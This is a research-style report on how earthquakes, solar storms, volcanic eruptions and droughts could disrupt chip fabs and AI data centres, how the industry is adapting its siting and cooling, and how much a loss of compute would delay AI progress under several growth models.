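The 1999 earthquake in central Taiwan caused power cuts across the island and lasting production delays for chipmakers, according to the catastrophe modeller RMS (2024). It also damaged the port of Taichung, where repairs cost an estimated $150 million. In Japan, the chipmaker Renesas needed nearly three months to restart its Naka fab after the March 2011 earthquake.

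A natural disaster would probably have to destroy buildings or many specialised machines to halt AI hardware growth for a year or more. If an earthquake wrecked 50 of the machines that print leading-edge circuits, and their only manufacturer could build 50 a year, replacing them would take its entire output for a year, leaving none for other chipmakers. Rebuilding a whole chip factory would take longer.

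A single earthquake is unlikely to wreck all of TSMC's sites in Taiwan. Hsinchu is about 200 km from Tainan, and the shaking from the January 2025 earthquake weakened noticeably between them. The most plausible disaster would therefore disable one cluster of fabs for a long time and cause shorter stoppages elsewhere.

Seismologists can only roughly estimate the chance of a large earthquake. In 2015, the Taiwan Earthquake Model put the chance of a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in southwestern Taiwan within 30 years at about 60%, according to Liberty Times. That is about 3% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The January 2025 earthquake was almost that large and didn't cause a long halt, so a magnitude 6.5 earthquake would not necessarily cause one.

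A magnitude 7 earthquake close to Tainan would be more dangerous. Taipei Times' *High-risk faults lie beneath Chianan* names four faults on the plain around Chiayi and Tainan that seismologists have long considered hazardous. For one of them, the Meishan fault at Chiayi, *Assessment of seismic hazard associated with the Meishan fault in Central Taiwan* cites a best estimate of one magnitude 7.1 earthquake every 162 years. That would be a 6% chance per decade if every year were equally risky. The study says the next would come around 2070 if these earthquakes recurred at regular intervals, but that such regularity is very unlikely.

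Neha and colleagues (2025), in *Earth, Planets and Space*, find that much of the ground movement in southwestern Taiwan may not build up to earthquakes. But earthstuff's *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment For Taiwan* reports that the newest national hazard model allows for several faults breaking together, which can produce a larger earthquake than any one of them would alone.

Estimating damage from shaking is the weakest step in this analysis. TSMC doesn't publish how much shaking its buildings and machines can survive, so nobody outside the company can turn these odds into a probability of losing a fab for a year.

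### How a solar storm damages transformers

The Sun sometimes throws out huge clouds of magnetised gas. When one hits the Earth, its magnetic field fluctuates, which creates an electric field in the ground. The electric field is stronger where the rock conducts electricity poorly. It drives current through long power lines, which connect to the ground through the transformers at each end.

Suppose the field is 5 volts per kilometre along a 200 km line. That adds up to 1,000 volts. If the whole circuit has a resistance of 5 ohms, 200 amps will flow, or about 67 amps in each of the line's three phases.

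The current changes so slowly that it acts like direct current in a transformer. It magnetizes the iron core too strongly in one direction, so the core saturates for half of every cycle. The magnetic field then spreads outside the core and heats the windings and surrounding steel, which can ruin the transformer. Saturated transformers also put an extra load on the grid, which lowers its voltage.

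A storm can therefore cause two kinds of blackout. A voltage collapse may cut power to millions of people for hours, as in March 1989, when the Quebec grid collapsed in about 90 seconds and more than six million people lost power for around nine hours. If large transformers burn out, fewer people may lose power, but some could wait months for it to return.

### How many transformers would fail?

*Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger, 2024) reports that published views on these storms range from no risk to trillions of dollars of damage and years of recovery. Few studies publish a comparable count of failed transformers, so their estimates have to be compared by the number of people who would lose power.

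Oughton, Bor and colleagues modelled space weather risks to the United States in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024). Verma, Bor and colleagues adapted that method to Virginia in *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026).

| Study | Storm expected once in | People who would lose power |
|---|---|---|
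| Oughton and colleagues | 100 years | 4.1 million Americans (1.2%) |
| Oughton and colleagues | 250 years | 5.7 million Americans (1.7%) |
| Verma and colleagues | 250 years | 535,000 Virginians (6%) |
| Rivers and colleagues | 10,000 years | about 1% of Europe and North America |

Oughton and colleagues expect a severe but fairly ordinary storm to cut off power to a larger share of people than Rivers and colleagues expect from a storm 40 times rarer. This is partly because the two groups count different outages. Rivers and colleagues count only outages that last months to years, and only at sites where more than a third of the transformers overheat, because they assume that utilities can replace up to a third with spares. Oughton and colleagues also count outages where protective equipment wrongly switches off a substation, which engineers might fix quickly.

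All of these models are weak. Reviewers told Rivers and colleagues that their regional results could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and they have not revised the paper. Oughton and colleagues compared their modelled currents with measurements from the May 2024 storm and found correlations ranging from 0.02 to 0.70.

The weakest step is the assumption about how much current destroys a transformer. Verma and colleagues assume that the current that gives a new transformer a 50% chance of failing is between 75 and 125 amps per phase. But 75 amps is only the level at which NERC requires a check for overheating. Their model also estimates that the May 2024 storm put 323,000 Virginians at risk of a blackout, but no such blackout occurred. The model may therefore overstate transformer damage. It could also understate short blackouts, because it leaves out voltage collapse.

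If the return periods are right, a 250-year storm has about a 4% chance of occurring in any decade. But the return periods are based on only 39 years of historical records.

Replacement large transformers now take two to four years to arrive, longer than most of these studies assume. The US Department of Energy reported waits of 5 to 16 months in 2014, and Verma and colleagues base their main results on a one-year wait. Utilities can restore service to many customers much sooner by using spares or rerouting power, so Oughton and colleagues give restoration times ranging from days to more than a year.

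Operators can also act before a storm arrives, but a bad choice can increase losses. Verma and colleagues modelled disconnecting small groups of Virginia substations for six hours to protect them. One plan increased losses in 10 of 12 storms because it sent more current elsewhere. Another reduced losses in all 12, though the researchers had used three of those storms to design it.

Data centres are in more danger than Taiwan's fabs, because these currents are generally weaker at low magnetic latitudes like Taiwan's. Oughton and colleagues find particularly high risk in Wisconsin, where Microsoft is building its Fairwater campus. A site that lost its transformers could be short of power for a year or more, far longer than its diesel would last. Demand for replacement transformers would also compete with demand from new data centres. No study has estimated either effect, but a year-long worldwide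 halt looks unlikely if only 1 or 2% of customers lose power.

### Volcanoes near trade routes

The Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) ranks eruptions by size, and each step up generally means about ten times as much erupted material. Researchers who study global catastrophes usually focus on eruptions of VEI 7 and 8. *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021) argues that eruptions of VEI 3 to 6 may now matter more if they happen near one of the few regions where the world has concentrated its shipping lanes, air routes, cables and factories.

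The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which rated 4 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was 100 times larger but cost about $740 million in 2021 money.

Mani and colleagues identify seven such "pinch points", including the Strait of Malacca, the Luzon Strait and northern Taiwan. The Tatun volcanoes stand on the edge of Taipei. An explosive eruption there could bury the area in ash, close the port and damage the grid that supplies TSMC.

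The general argument is convincing, but less so when applied to chips, where the weakest step is the link from a Tatun eruption to a long halt at the fabs. Mani and colleagues give no probability for an eruption. They date Tatun's known activity to between 2.8 million and 200,000 years ago, though recent earthquakes suggest the volcanoes remain active. TSMC's headquarters is about 70 km away and its Tainan fabs are more than 250 km away, so the effect of the ash would depend heavily on the wind.

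A halt of days or weeks seems more plausible than one of a year. Wet volcanic ash can short-circuit outdoor electrical equipment, but crews can clean it. Chips are light, and their shipment can be delayed until an airport reopens, but Taiwan's gas stocks would run down much faster if ash also closed its LNG terminals. No study has modelled these effects for AI hardware.

### What a very large eruption would do

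A very large volcanic eruption could slow the growth of AI hardware without damaging a fab. If it puts enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere, the resulting haze reflects sunlight and cools the Earth for a few years. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, a VEI 7, brought frosts and crop failures to Europe.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) adds that such an eruption could disrupt the monsoons in Africa and Asia. Food prices would rise, and countries might ban food exports, which would spread the shortage to their trading partners. Wind and solar output would also fall. Governments and investors would have urgent reasons to spend on food and energy instead of data centres, perhaps for longer than a year.

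Eruptions of about this size occurred in 946, 1257 and 1815, or roughly once every 360 years, though old records are incomplete. The economic step is the weakest because nobody appears to have estimated how much AI investment would continue during a world food crisis, and the largest technology companies might keep building after poorer buyers stopped.

### Several disasters at once

In its *2024 Annual Report*, TSMC warns investors about the effects of "one or more natural disasters" alongside possible shortages of electricity and water. It isn't especially rare for a disaster and a shortage to coincide. Taiwan has been in severe drought for about a quarter of the past six years, so an earthquake at a random time in that period had about a one-in-four chance of striking during a drought.

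In 2026, TSMC got through a drought, the Gulf shock and the Kumamoto earthquake within about six months because none of them stopped it from coping with the others.

An earthquake in Taiwan during a drought, by contrast, could break the pipes that move water between reservoirs and the roads that water trucks use. It could also close the LNG terminals, leaving the island with only its stored gas.

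The length of the halt would then depend on the order of repairs as much as on how long each one takes. Suppose the grid needs six weeks of work and a fab needs four. The fab is idle for six weeks if crews can repair both at once, but for ten if engineers need grid power before they can test its machines. Such delays could turn several manageable shocks into a halt of many months, but no study has estimated how likely these shocks are to occur together or how the combination would affect AI hardware.

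## How is the industry adapting, and is AI moving to safer places?

Climate risk has had little visible effect on where companies build AI data centres. It has had more effect on how they build them, though many of those changes began as ways to save electricity, water or time.

### Where the new capacity is going

*Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), an update from the property firm JLL, reports that North America had 66 GW of data centres under construction in mid-2026. Texas has the most capacity running or under construction, at 26 GW, followed by Virginia at 13 GW. "Frontier" markets such as West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas account for 77% of the pipeline, up from JLL's previous half-yearly figure of 64%, which Zurich North America cites.

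First Street concludes that some of the largest and fastest-growing hubs, including northern Virginia, Johor and Marseille, are in the riskiest places. The Carolinas and Virginia come fifth and sixth on its list of the riskiest markets. These are good examples, but they aren't a comparison of growth and risk across all 97 markets.

A developer who moves from northern Virginia to West Texas mostly trades one set of hazards for another, since Zurich warns of more tornadoes and hail in the interior. First Street's tests for acute risk don't include hail, so the new site could score better and still lead to more insurance claims.

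Drought doesn't seem to deter developers much either. Of 809 planned US data centres, 517 are in areas that had drought warnings in the past year, according to a Guardian analysis cited by Fortune (2026). Only 3% of planned US sites are in earthquake-prone areas, according to MS Amlin figures in TechRadar, but California's expensive land and power may explain that just as well as caution about earthquakes.

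### Why power comes first

For the *Foley 2026 Data Center Development Report*, Farris, Conrad and colleagues (2026) asked more than 100 people in the US industry to choose up to three main obstacles to development. 48% chose energy supply, more than any other option. Only 10% chose water, though 25% expected it to be a main obstacle between now and 2030. Weather wasn't among the 14 options, so the survey can't show how many developers worry about it.

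*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews research on site selection and finds that developers avoid high-hazard zones or pay to strengthen their buildings, but that access to power often overrides concerns about water. Hazards probably affect the choice of plot within a region more than the choice of region.

Putting power first usually makes sense for a single company. In the earlier flood example, the expected loss was $35 million a year, including the servers. If the site's $2.5 billion of equipment lasts five years, each year of use must be worth at least $500 million to pay for it. Getting power a year sooner at a risky site than at a safe one would therefore cover 14 years of expected flood losses. The gain is smaller if the chips can run elsewhere during the wait, and a developer with large debts might not survive a single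 bad flood.

Many companies follow the same reasoning and choose the same places. Swiss Re warns that developers are building several campuses within about 20 miles of one another, as they have around Abilene, so one storm could hit them all. No single company has much reason to consider that shared risk when choosing a site.

Tax terms can also be generous. Officials in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, approved an industrial revenue bond for a Stargate campus. Oracle (2025) expects up to $165 billion of private investment over the project's life and $360 million in payments to the county in place of taxes, or about 0.2% of the investment. In its fact sheet on the Stargate sites, Oracle discusses power, water, jobs and taxes but doesn't mention storms, floods or heatwaves.

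### The Nordic countries and Canada

AI companies are building in cooler countries, but mostly for their electricity supply. Area Development, citing the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that the Nordic countries have surplus power and stable regulation.

The developer Nscale is building a 230 MW site near Narvik, in Arctic Norway, according to Viseth (2026), in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet*. OpenAI is a customer. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reports that a contractor has orders for three buildings totalling 100 MW and plans to finish them in 2027. The completed site will use eight times as much electricity as the municipality does now, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Norweskie miasto przeżywa gorączkę złota. Wszystko przez centrum AI*.

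But Nscale is also planning a campus in West Virginia that could become the largest AI data centre in the United States, with its own gas power station (Sævold (2026), in *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*). This suggests that the company is probably not choosing sites mainly for a cool climate.

Norway also has little room for more data centres. Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* reports that developers have requested about 34 GW of grid capacity for data centres, more than the country's peak demand of about 25 GW. Only 0.8 GW is connected, and another 4.2 GW is reserved. On 9 November 2026 the grid operator, Statnett, paused new reservations until at least August 2027. Even if developers built everything with a reservation, Norway would have 5 GW, less than a fifth of the Texas total.

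Moving north also carries risks. Hydropower supplies about 90% of Norway's electricity, so a drought there threatens data centres' power supply rather than their cooling water. Rystad Energy expects demand to cut Norway's net electricity exports by 71% between 2027 and 2030. A dry year could then make the country a net importer and raise winter prices to about €290 per megawatt-hour. XDI also rates one of three planned sites in Nordland, the county that includes Narvik, at high risk from rainwater flooding if built to the weaker design.

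There is less sign of a move to Canada. Toronto and Montreal are among First Street's ten safest markets, but XDI lists only 37 planned data centres in Canada and 1,562 in the United States. Fourteen of the 37 are in Alberta, which has plenty of gas, and three of those 14 are at high risk with the weaker design, mostly from river flooding. Power is short there too. In June 2025, Alberta's grid operator capped new large connections at 1,200 MW until 2028, after developers asked for more than 16,000 MW.

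### Warmer coolant and reclaimed water

Nvidia's latest AI servers can use cooling liquid at up to 45°C, as 许 reports, so they need chillers much less often. Nvidia estimates that each extra degree cuts the energy cost of cooling by about 4%, so a ten-degree increase would save roughly a third.

Warmer liquid also provides spare capacity in a heatwave. In the earlier example of a 10 MW hall with five radiators, the liquid reached the radiators at 50°C, and the hall lost a quarter of its servers when the air was at 41°C. If the liquid arrived at 60°C, any four of the radiators could carry the full load at that air temperature.

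Cooling with warmer liquid has drawbacks. Chips that already run warm will reach their safety limit sooner if a pump stops. Older servers may need colder liquid, and air-cooled equipment does not benefit.

Operators have adopted closed-loop cooling largely to save water. Oracle expects each Abilene building to use about 48,000 litres a year for its cooling system, roughly an eighth of what an average American household uses. The Star's *The hidden threat to the AI boom no one is talking about* (2026) reports that Microsoft's newer AI design consumes no water for cooling. But winter weather reportedly disabled liquid-cooling equipment at Abilene in early 2026, so a design that reduces the risk from drought can still be vulnerable to cold.

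Some designers now plan explicitly for a hotter climate. An executive at Johnson Controls, which makes cooling equipment, told CNBC that a European customer had recently put a "climate change factor" in its specifications. The executive had not seen one before, which suggests the practice is still rare.

Sites that evaporate water can use treated sewage instead of drinking water. Amazon said in 2025 that it was doing this at more than 20 data centres and planned to reach over 120 in the United States by 2030. Sewage keeps flowing in a drought, but there has to be enough of it nearby. A 100 MW building that relied on evaporation would need about 3.6 million litres a day, or the sewage of roughly 12,000 people at 300 litres each. Shackelford County in Texas has about 3,000 residents, and the ten-building Stargate campus that Vantage is building there will use closed-loop chillers. Reclaimed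 water therefore suits the suburbs of Virginia much better than the sparsely populated land that developers now favour.

### What a stronger building can and can't do

Zurich's engineers recommend hail-rated roofs, guards for outdoor equipment and early leak detection. The two ratings XDI gives each planned site indicate roughly how much the site could gain from better construction.

| Place | Main hazard | Planned sites | High risk, weaker design | High risk, advanced design |
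|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | River flooding | 12 | 33% | 0% |
| Missouri | Forest fire | 62 | 21% | 3% |
| South Korea | Rainwater flooding | 27 | 22% | 7% |
| Japan | Storm surge | 55 | 9% | 5% |
| France | Coastal flooding | 38 | 26% | 18% |
| Oklahoma | Forest fire | 8 | 63% | 38% |
| New Jersey | Storm surge | 5 | 20% | 20% |

Better construction helps most against rainwater, because drains and a raised floor can cope with half a metre of water. It helps least against the sea, where a storm surge can be several metres deep, so an owner in Nouvelle-Aquitaine or New Jersey may have to choose a different plot.

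Strengthening buildings can be cheap where it works. In the earlier flood example, moving the electrical equipment to a higher floor cut expected damage to a $1 billion building by $8 million a year. Even if this added 5% to construction costs, it would pay for itself in about six years, or sooner if the owner included avoided damage to the servers.

A data centre's owner has much less control over the grid, the roads and the water supply than over the building. In XDI's European model, outside failures raise the risk of disruption tenfold. If that is right, a building that no storm could damage would still suffer nine-tenths of the disruption. Allianz Commercial similarly estimates that more than 90% of modelled losses from business interruption arise upstream of the site.

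A flood in Porto Alegre, Brazil, supports the general point, though not the exact share. In May 2024, 21 of the city's 35 known data centres went offline, according to *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025). One suffered extensive damage to its electrical systems and generators after the government shut down a pumping station to protect residents from electric shocks. Data centres on high floors stayed dry, but their operators turned them off after a week. Keeping generators fuelled and working is very difficult when a flood lasts a month.

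### On-site power

Swiss Re reports that roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity could have its own power generation. The main motive is to get power sooner. In a survey by Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power systems, 61% of developers said they would install them if utilities couldn't deliver power on time (Techstrong IT).

Oracle's fact sheet describes plans for gas power at three sites. Gas engines will power the Shackelford campus, and gas turbines will power the New Mexico campus independently of the local grid. At Abilene, which has a grid connection, gas turbines will eventually serve as backup in place of diesel generators.

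The Abilene arrangement gives the best protection against weather because the site has two sources of power. The other two campuses will depend on their gas supply, which a freeze could cut off. If a storm wrecked a turbine, the owner might wait three years or more for a new one, based on Zurich's figures. The batteries that many sites install alongside the generators also add a fire risk.

### Spreading work across sites

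Cloud companies divide their data centres into regions that can fail independently. When Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, the company advised customers to move their work to other regions. The same method works for a storm if the sites are far enough apart. The Porto Alegre study recommends at least 30 km between sites, preferably with the backup on higher ground.

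The main cost of preparing to lose a site is spare capacity. If a company splits its work between two sites and wants each to be able to handle all of it, it must buy twice the computing it needs. With five sites, it needs only 25% extra to survive the loss of one. Few AI companies have that much to spare, and renting it in an emergency would be hard because the vacancy rate in North American data centres is about 1%.

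Cruzes rates serving AI models to users as moderately easy to move, because companies can run copies in several places. Training is much harder to move, so spreading computing across regions protects users of existing models more than it protects the development of new ones.

### Moving chip production out of Taiwan

Chip production is spreading too, mainly because governments want secure supplies in case of conflict or another shortage. The United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona fabs, and Germany is contributing about €5 billion to the company's joint venture in Dresden. Japan has promised up to ¥1.2 trillion for two fabs in Kumamoto.

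| Site | Chips | Local hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 4-nanometre since late 2024; 3-nanometre and newer planned | Scarce water, extreme heat |
| Kumamoto, Japan | Older kinds since late 2024; 3-nanometre planned at the second fab | Earthquakes, reliance on groundwater |
| Dresden, Germany | Older kinds for cars and industry, planned from 2027 | Brief power cuts |

Arizona is the only new location that already matters much to AI. It has far fewer damaging earthquakes than Taiwan and no typhoons, but it gets some of its water from the overused Colorado River. TSMC is building a water-recycling plant in Phoenix to recycle about 90% of the water it uses there. This will greatly reduce its demand but leave little room for further savings in a drought.

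The Arizona fabs still rely on Taiwan. TSMC introduces its newest processes there first, and all of its advanced packaging plants were on the island in late 2025. An AI processor made in Phoenix therefore had to cross the Pacific to be packaged before anyone could use it. An earthquake that closed those plants would delay chips from Arizona as well as Taiwan. New packaging plants in Arizona should reduce this dependence towards the end of the decade.

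### Data centres in orbit

A few companies want to put data centres in orbit. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in November 2025. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

The companies' main reason for putting computing in orbit is power, because a satellite in the right orbit has almost constant sunlight and needs no grid connection. They also mention saving water and land. Avoiding floods and heatwaves is at most a side benefit.

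Cooling is harder in space because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Cooling 100 MW of chips would take about 80,000 square metres of two-sided panels at 60°C (roughly 11 football pitches), even without counting the heat the panels would absorb from the Sun and the Earth. Satellites are also more exposed to solar storms than buildings. A fairly minor storm in February 2022 destroyed 38 newly launched Starlink satellites.

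## How much would a loss of computing slow AI progress?

A storm or power cut that idles some of the world's AI chips would probably delay AI progress by days. A year-long halt in Taiwanese chip production could delay it by most of a year. Nobody has measured either effect, so both estimates depend on how closely progress follows compute, which is disputed.

### A model that links progress to compute

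*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

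The model starts with two equations. The first links the time horizon, *Y*, to training:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *C* is the compute used for training and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *A* doubles, a company can get the same result with half the chips. *F* can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

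*E* is the compute used for experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experiments grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. That happens when *E*^λ and *A*^β grow at the same rate, so:

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, so both grow at the same rate, *g*. The result is:

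growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents larger training runs and λ/β represents better algorithms. If γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant because time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates. The two rates were also nearly equal. This fits fairly well with separate estimates of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which imply that the time horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute.

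Whitfill and colleagues also tested the first equation on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. Across 30 data points, a single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and test, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. Gains still showed some sign of shrinking at the largest scale, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive.

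The test provides no evidence for the second equation, which assumes that only compute limits research on algorithms. Adding human researchers to that equation changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's staff kept growing by 60% a year, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The projected delays come from slower spending

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They compared the result with a continuation of the past trend.

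| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them would happen after the slowdown begins.

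In this scenario, spending slows and compute grows more slowly for good, but no chips are destroyed and no factories stop. After a flood or an earthquake, the world would have fewer chips than planned, but growth could then return to its old rate. The delays of four to seven years are therefore a poor guide to what a natural disaster would do.

### The delay from a one-time loss

A simple formula gives the delay when a disaster removes part of the stock and growth then continues as before. Suppose the stock of installed compute grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*, so that it multiplies by e^*g* each year. A disaster removes a fraction *f*. The stock returns to its old level after a time *τ*, when:

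(1 − *f*) × e^(*gτ*) = 1

*τ* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) ÷ *g*

From then on, the stock is always as large as it would have been *τ* years earlier.

If compute triples every year, *g* is ln 3, or about 1.10. A disaster that destroys 10% of the stock then causes a delay of 0.105 ÷ 1.10 = 0.096 years, or about five weeks.

Losing new chips can cause a longer delay. Suppose the world starts the year with 100 units of compute and expects to end it with 300, but half of the 200 new units never arrive. It ends the year with 200 units, a third less than planned, and the delay is 4.4 months. If the next year's 600 new units arrive as planned, the world has 800 units instead of 900, and the delay shrinks to about 1.3 months. But if the disaster also holds back factory construction, so that the next year's additions are a third smaller, the delay stays at 4.4 months.

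The faster compute grows, the sooner it recovers from a loss of chips. If it grew by only 50% a year, losing 10% of the stock would set it back about 14 weeks instead of five.

The formula gives the delay in compute, but the delay in AI progress should be smaller at first. A disaster that destroys chips doesn't erase what researchers have learned about algorithms, and companies can keep copies of their existing models elsewhere. With λ/β at 0.95, the equations in Whitfill and colleagues' model imply that AI progress would immediately be delayed by only about half as much as compute. The rest of the delay would build up as researchers missed experiments, and much of it might never appear if replacement chips came quickly.

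### One late site and a long halt in Taiwan

The computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. This figure compares all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to the same quarter of 2025, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The 4.6-fold growth in both titles is in capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and how fast chips exchange data.

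Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and that roughly 16 million of these were running. If both numbers grew 2.6-fold a year, about 26 million would be running by mid-2026, and total sales would reach about 52 million by the end of that year. These figures are rough, as most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

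The Denton site, which weather delayed by 60 days, accounts for about 1% of the mid-2026 running total. If the whole site was late, the world's compute was about four days behind schedule until the site opened. The lasting loss was much smaller. The chips missed 60 days of work, which equals about 14 hours of the whole world's AI computing.

A halt in Taiwan would be far more serious. The table assumes that it would stop 90% of new AI compute, since nearly all advanced packaging is on the island. The calculation starts from 52 million H100-equivalents and growth of 2.6-fold a year. The last two columns show the delay a year after production resumes, first if factories return to the output originally planned for that date, and then if they return to their pre-halt output and expand from there.

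| Length of halt | Delay when it ends | A year later, output back to plan | A year later, expansion also held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.7 months | 1.0 month | 2.9 months |
| 6 months | 5.3 months | 1.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | 10.1 months | 3.0 months | 11.3 months |

The last column is probably closer to what would follow a very destructive earthquake, because TSMC would have to replace broken machines before it could add new ones. Construction in Arizona and South Korea could continue, though, which would reduce the delay. The halt would also take some weeks or months to affect data centres, since finished chips already on their way would keep arriving.

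The calculation applies only if factories lose output. The 2026 helium shock hardly registers in it, because TSMC kept shipping more wafers.

Factories could shorten the delay further by producing more than planned, but they have little spare capacity. According to CNAS, TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Customers have already booked all the output of a fourth Arizona fab that TSMC hasn't started building. In the past, AI companies got more chips by outbidding phone makers for space in the same factories. That is getting harder as AI takes a larger share of production, and AI already accounts for most of the demand for working memory.

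### Can companies protect research by cutting off customers?

AI companies use the same kinds of chips for research and for serving customers, so they could respond to a loss of computing by moving chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two uses in 2025.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, 50 for research and 50 for serving customers, and loses 10 in a disaster. It can keep research at 50 if it cuts the customers' share to 40. The disaster then has no direct effect on research, but customers lose a fifth of their service.

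Moving compute from customers to research helps much less when new chips stop arriving, because research compute normally has to keep growing. Even if the company stopped serving customers, it could only double its research compute. At growth of 2.6-fold a year, that would make up for just under nine months of missed growth.

Companies could also rent chips from others. At the end of 2025, the five leading AI developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, or 38% of the total running. If they had rented all the rest, their compute would have grown 2.6-fold, about one year's growth. In practice they would get only some of those chips, because the other users have contracts and work of their own.

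Both options are expensive. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company that turned away customers would lose revenue that pays for its next chips, and might lose some of those customers to a competitor. Reallocation therefore works well against a loss lasting weeks. It could soften the effect of a year-long halt, but not for every company at once, because they would be bidding for the same spare chips.

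### What if AI does the research?

If AI systems could do most of the work of AI researchers, they might find better algorithms quickly enough to make up for missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that only compute for experiments limits progress, so adding human or AI researchers can't speed it up. They say their model would no longer be accurate once AI could drive rapid progress through software alone.

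A loss of chips could slow progress even if AI systems are doing research. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 promising ideas a month and enough chips to test 100 of them. If AI researchers raise the number of ideas to 10,000, the laboratory can still test only 100. It might choose better ideas or design tests that need less computing, but its progress would speed up by much less than tenfold, and losing chips would still reduce the number of tests. AI researchers also run on chips, so a shortage would mean fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments.

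Automated research could therefore make progress rely either less or more on new chips, depending on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Neither the time-horizon trend nor the test on two model families establishes how much that is.

### A model with a weaker dependence on compute

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of how countries could agree to pause AI development, assumes that progress depends less on compute. Under its assumptions, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the pace. It also assumes that more capable models speed up research by up to ten times for the same compute.

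Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, while compute doubles every six months. The table compares the delay formula with the delay that Gan's equation gives for the end of that period, if each loss comes at the beginning and companies keep using the same share of their compute for research.

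| Loss | Delay in compute | Delay in progress, Gan's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute | 4 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 50% of compute | 6 months | 4.1 months |
| No growth in compute for a year, then growth as before | 12 months | 7.1 months |

The delays are shorter mainly because existing chips keep producing progress, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' main result, progress stops if compute stops growing.

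This result describes the long run, and the two models differ less over a single year. Whitfill and colleagues' second equation also lets algorithms improve for a while on a fixed number of chips. They estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, though the data are consistent with anything from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If β were 1, an illustrative value, algorithms would still improve 2.25-fold in a year without growth in compute, even though training runs would stop growing.

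Gan assumed the square-root relationship and did not estimate it from data. It is mainly useful for checking how much the answer depends on the model. Under these assumptions, a one-year stop in compute growth would delay AI progress by between seven months and a year, a serious delay even at the low end.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a second paper by the same economist, describes how a laboratory that starts late could recover some ground. If compute quadruples during a year's delay, the laboratory can carry out its original research plan with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for other work, including faster research. This would help a company whose project was held up while chips kept arriving, but not after a halt in Taiwan's chip production, because compute would hardly grow during the wait.

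### Uneven losses

Losing a single site can delay one company far more than it delays the world as a whole. At the end of 2025, about 500,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents were at a single Amazon campus in Indiana. If a tornado had destroyed them all, the world would have lost about 3% of its running compute, a delay of 12 days. Anthropic would have lost 42% of its compute. Even with its compute growing fourfold a year, it would have been delayed by almost five months, unless it could rent replacements. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was even more concentrated, with nearly 90% of its compute at two sites in Memphis.

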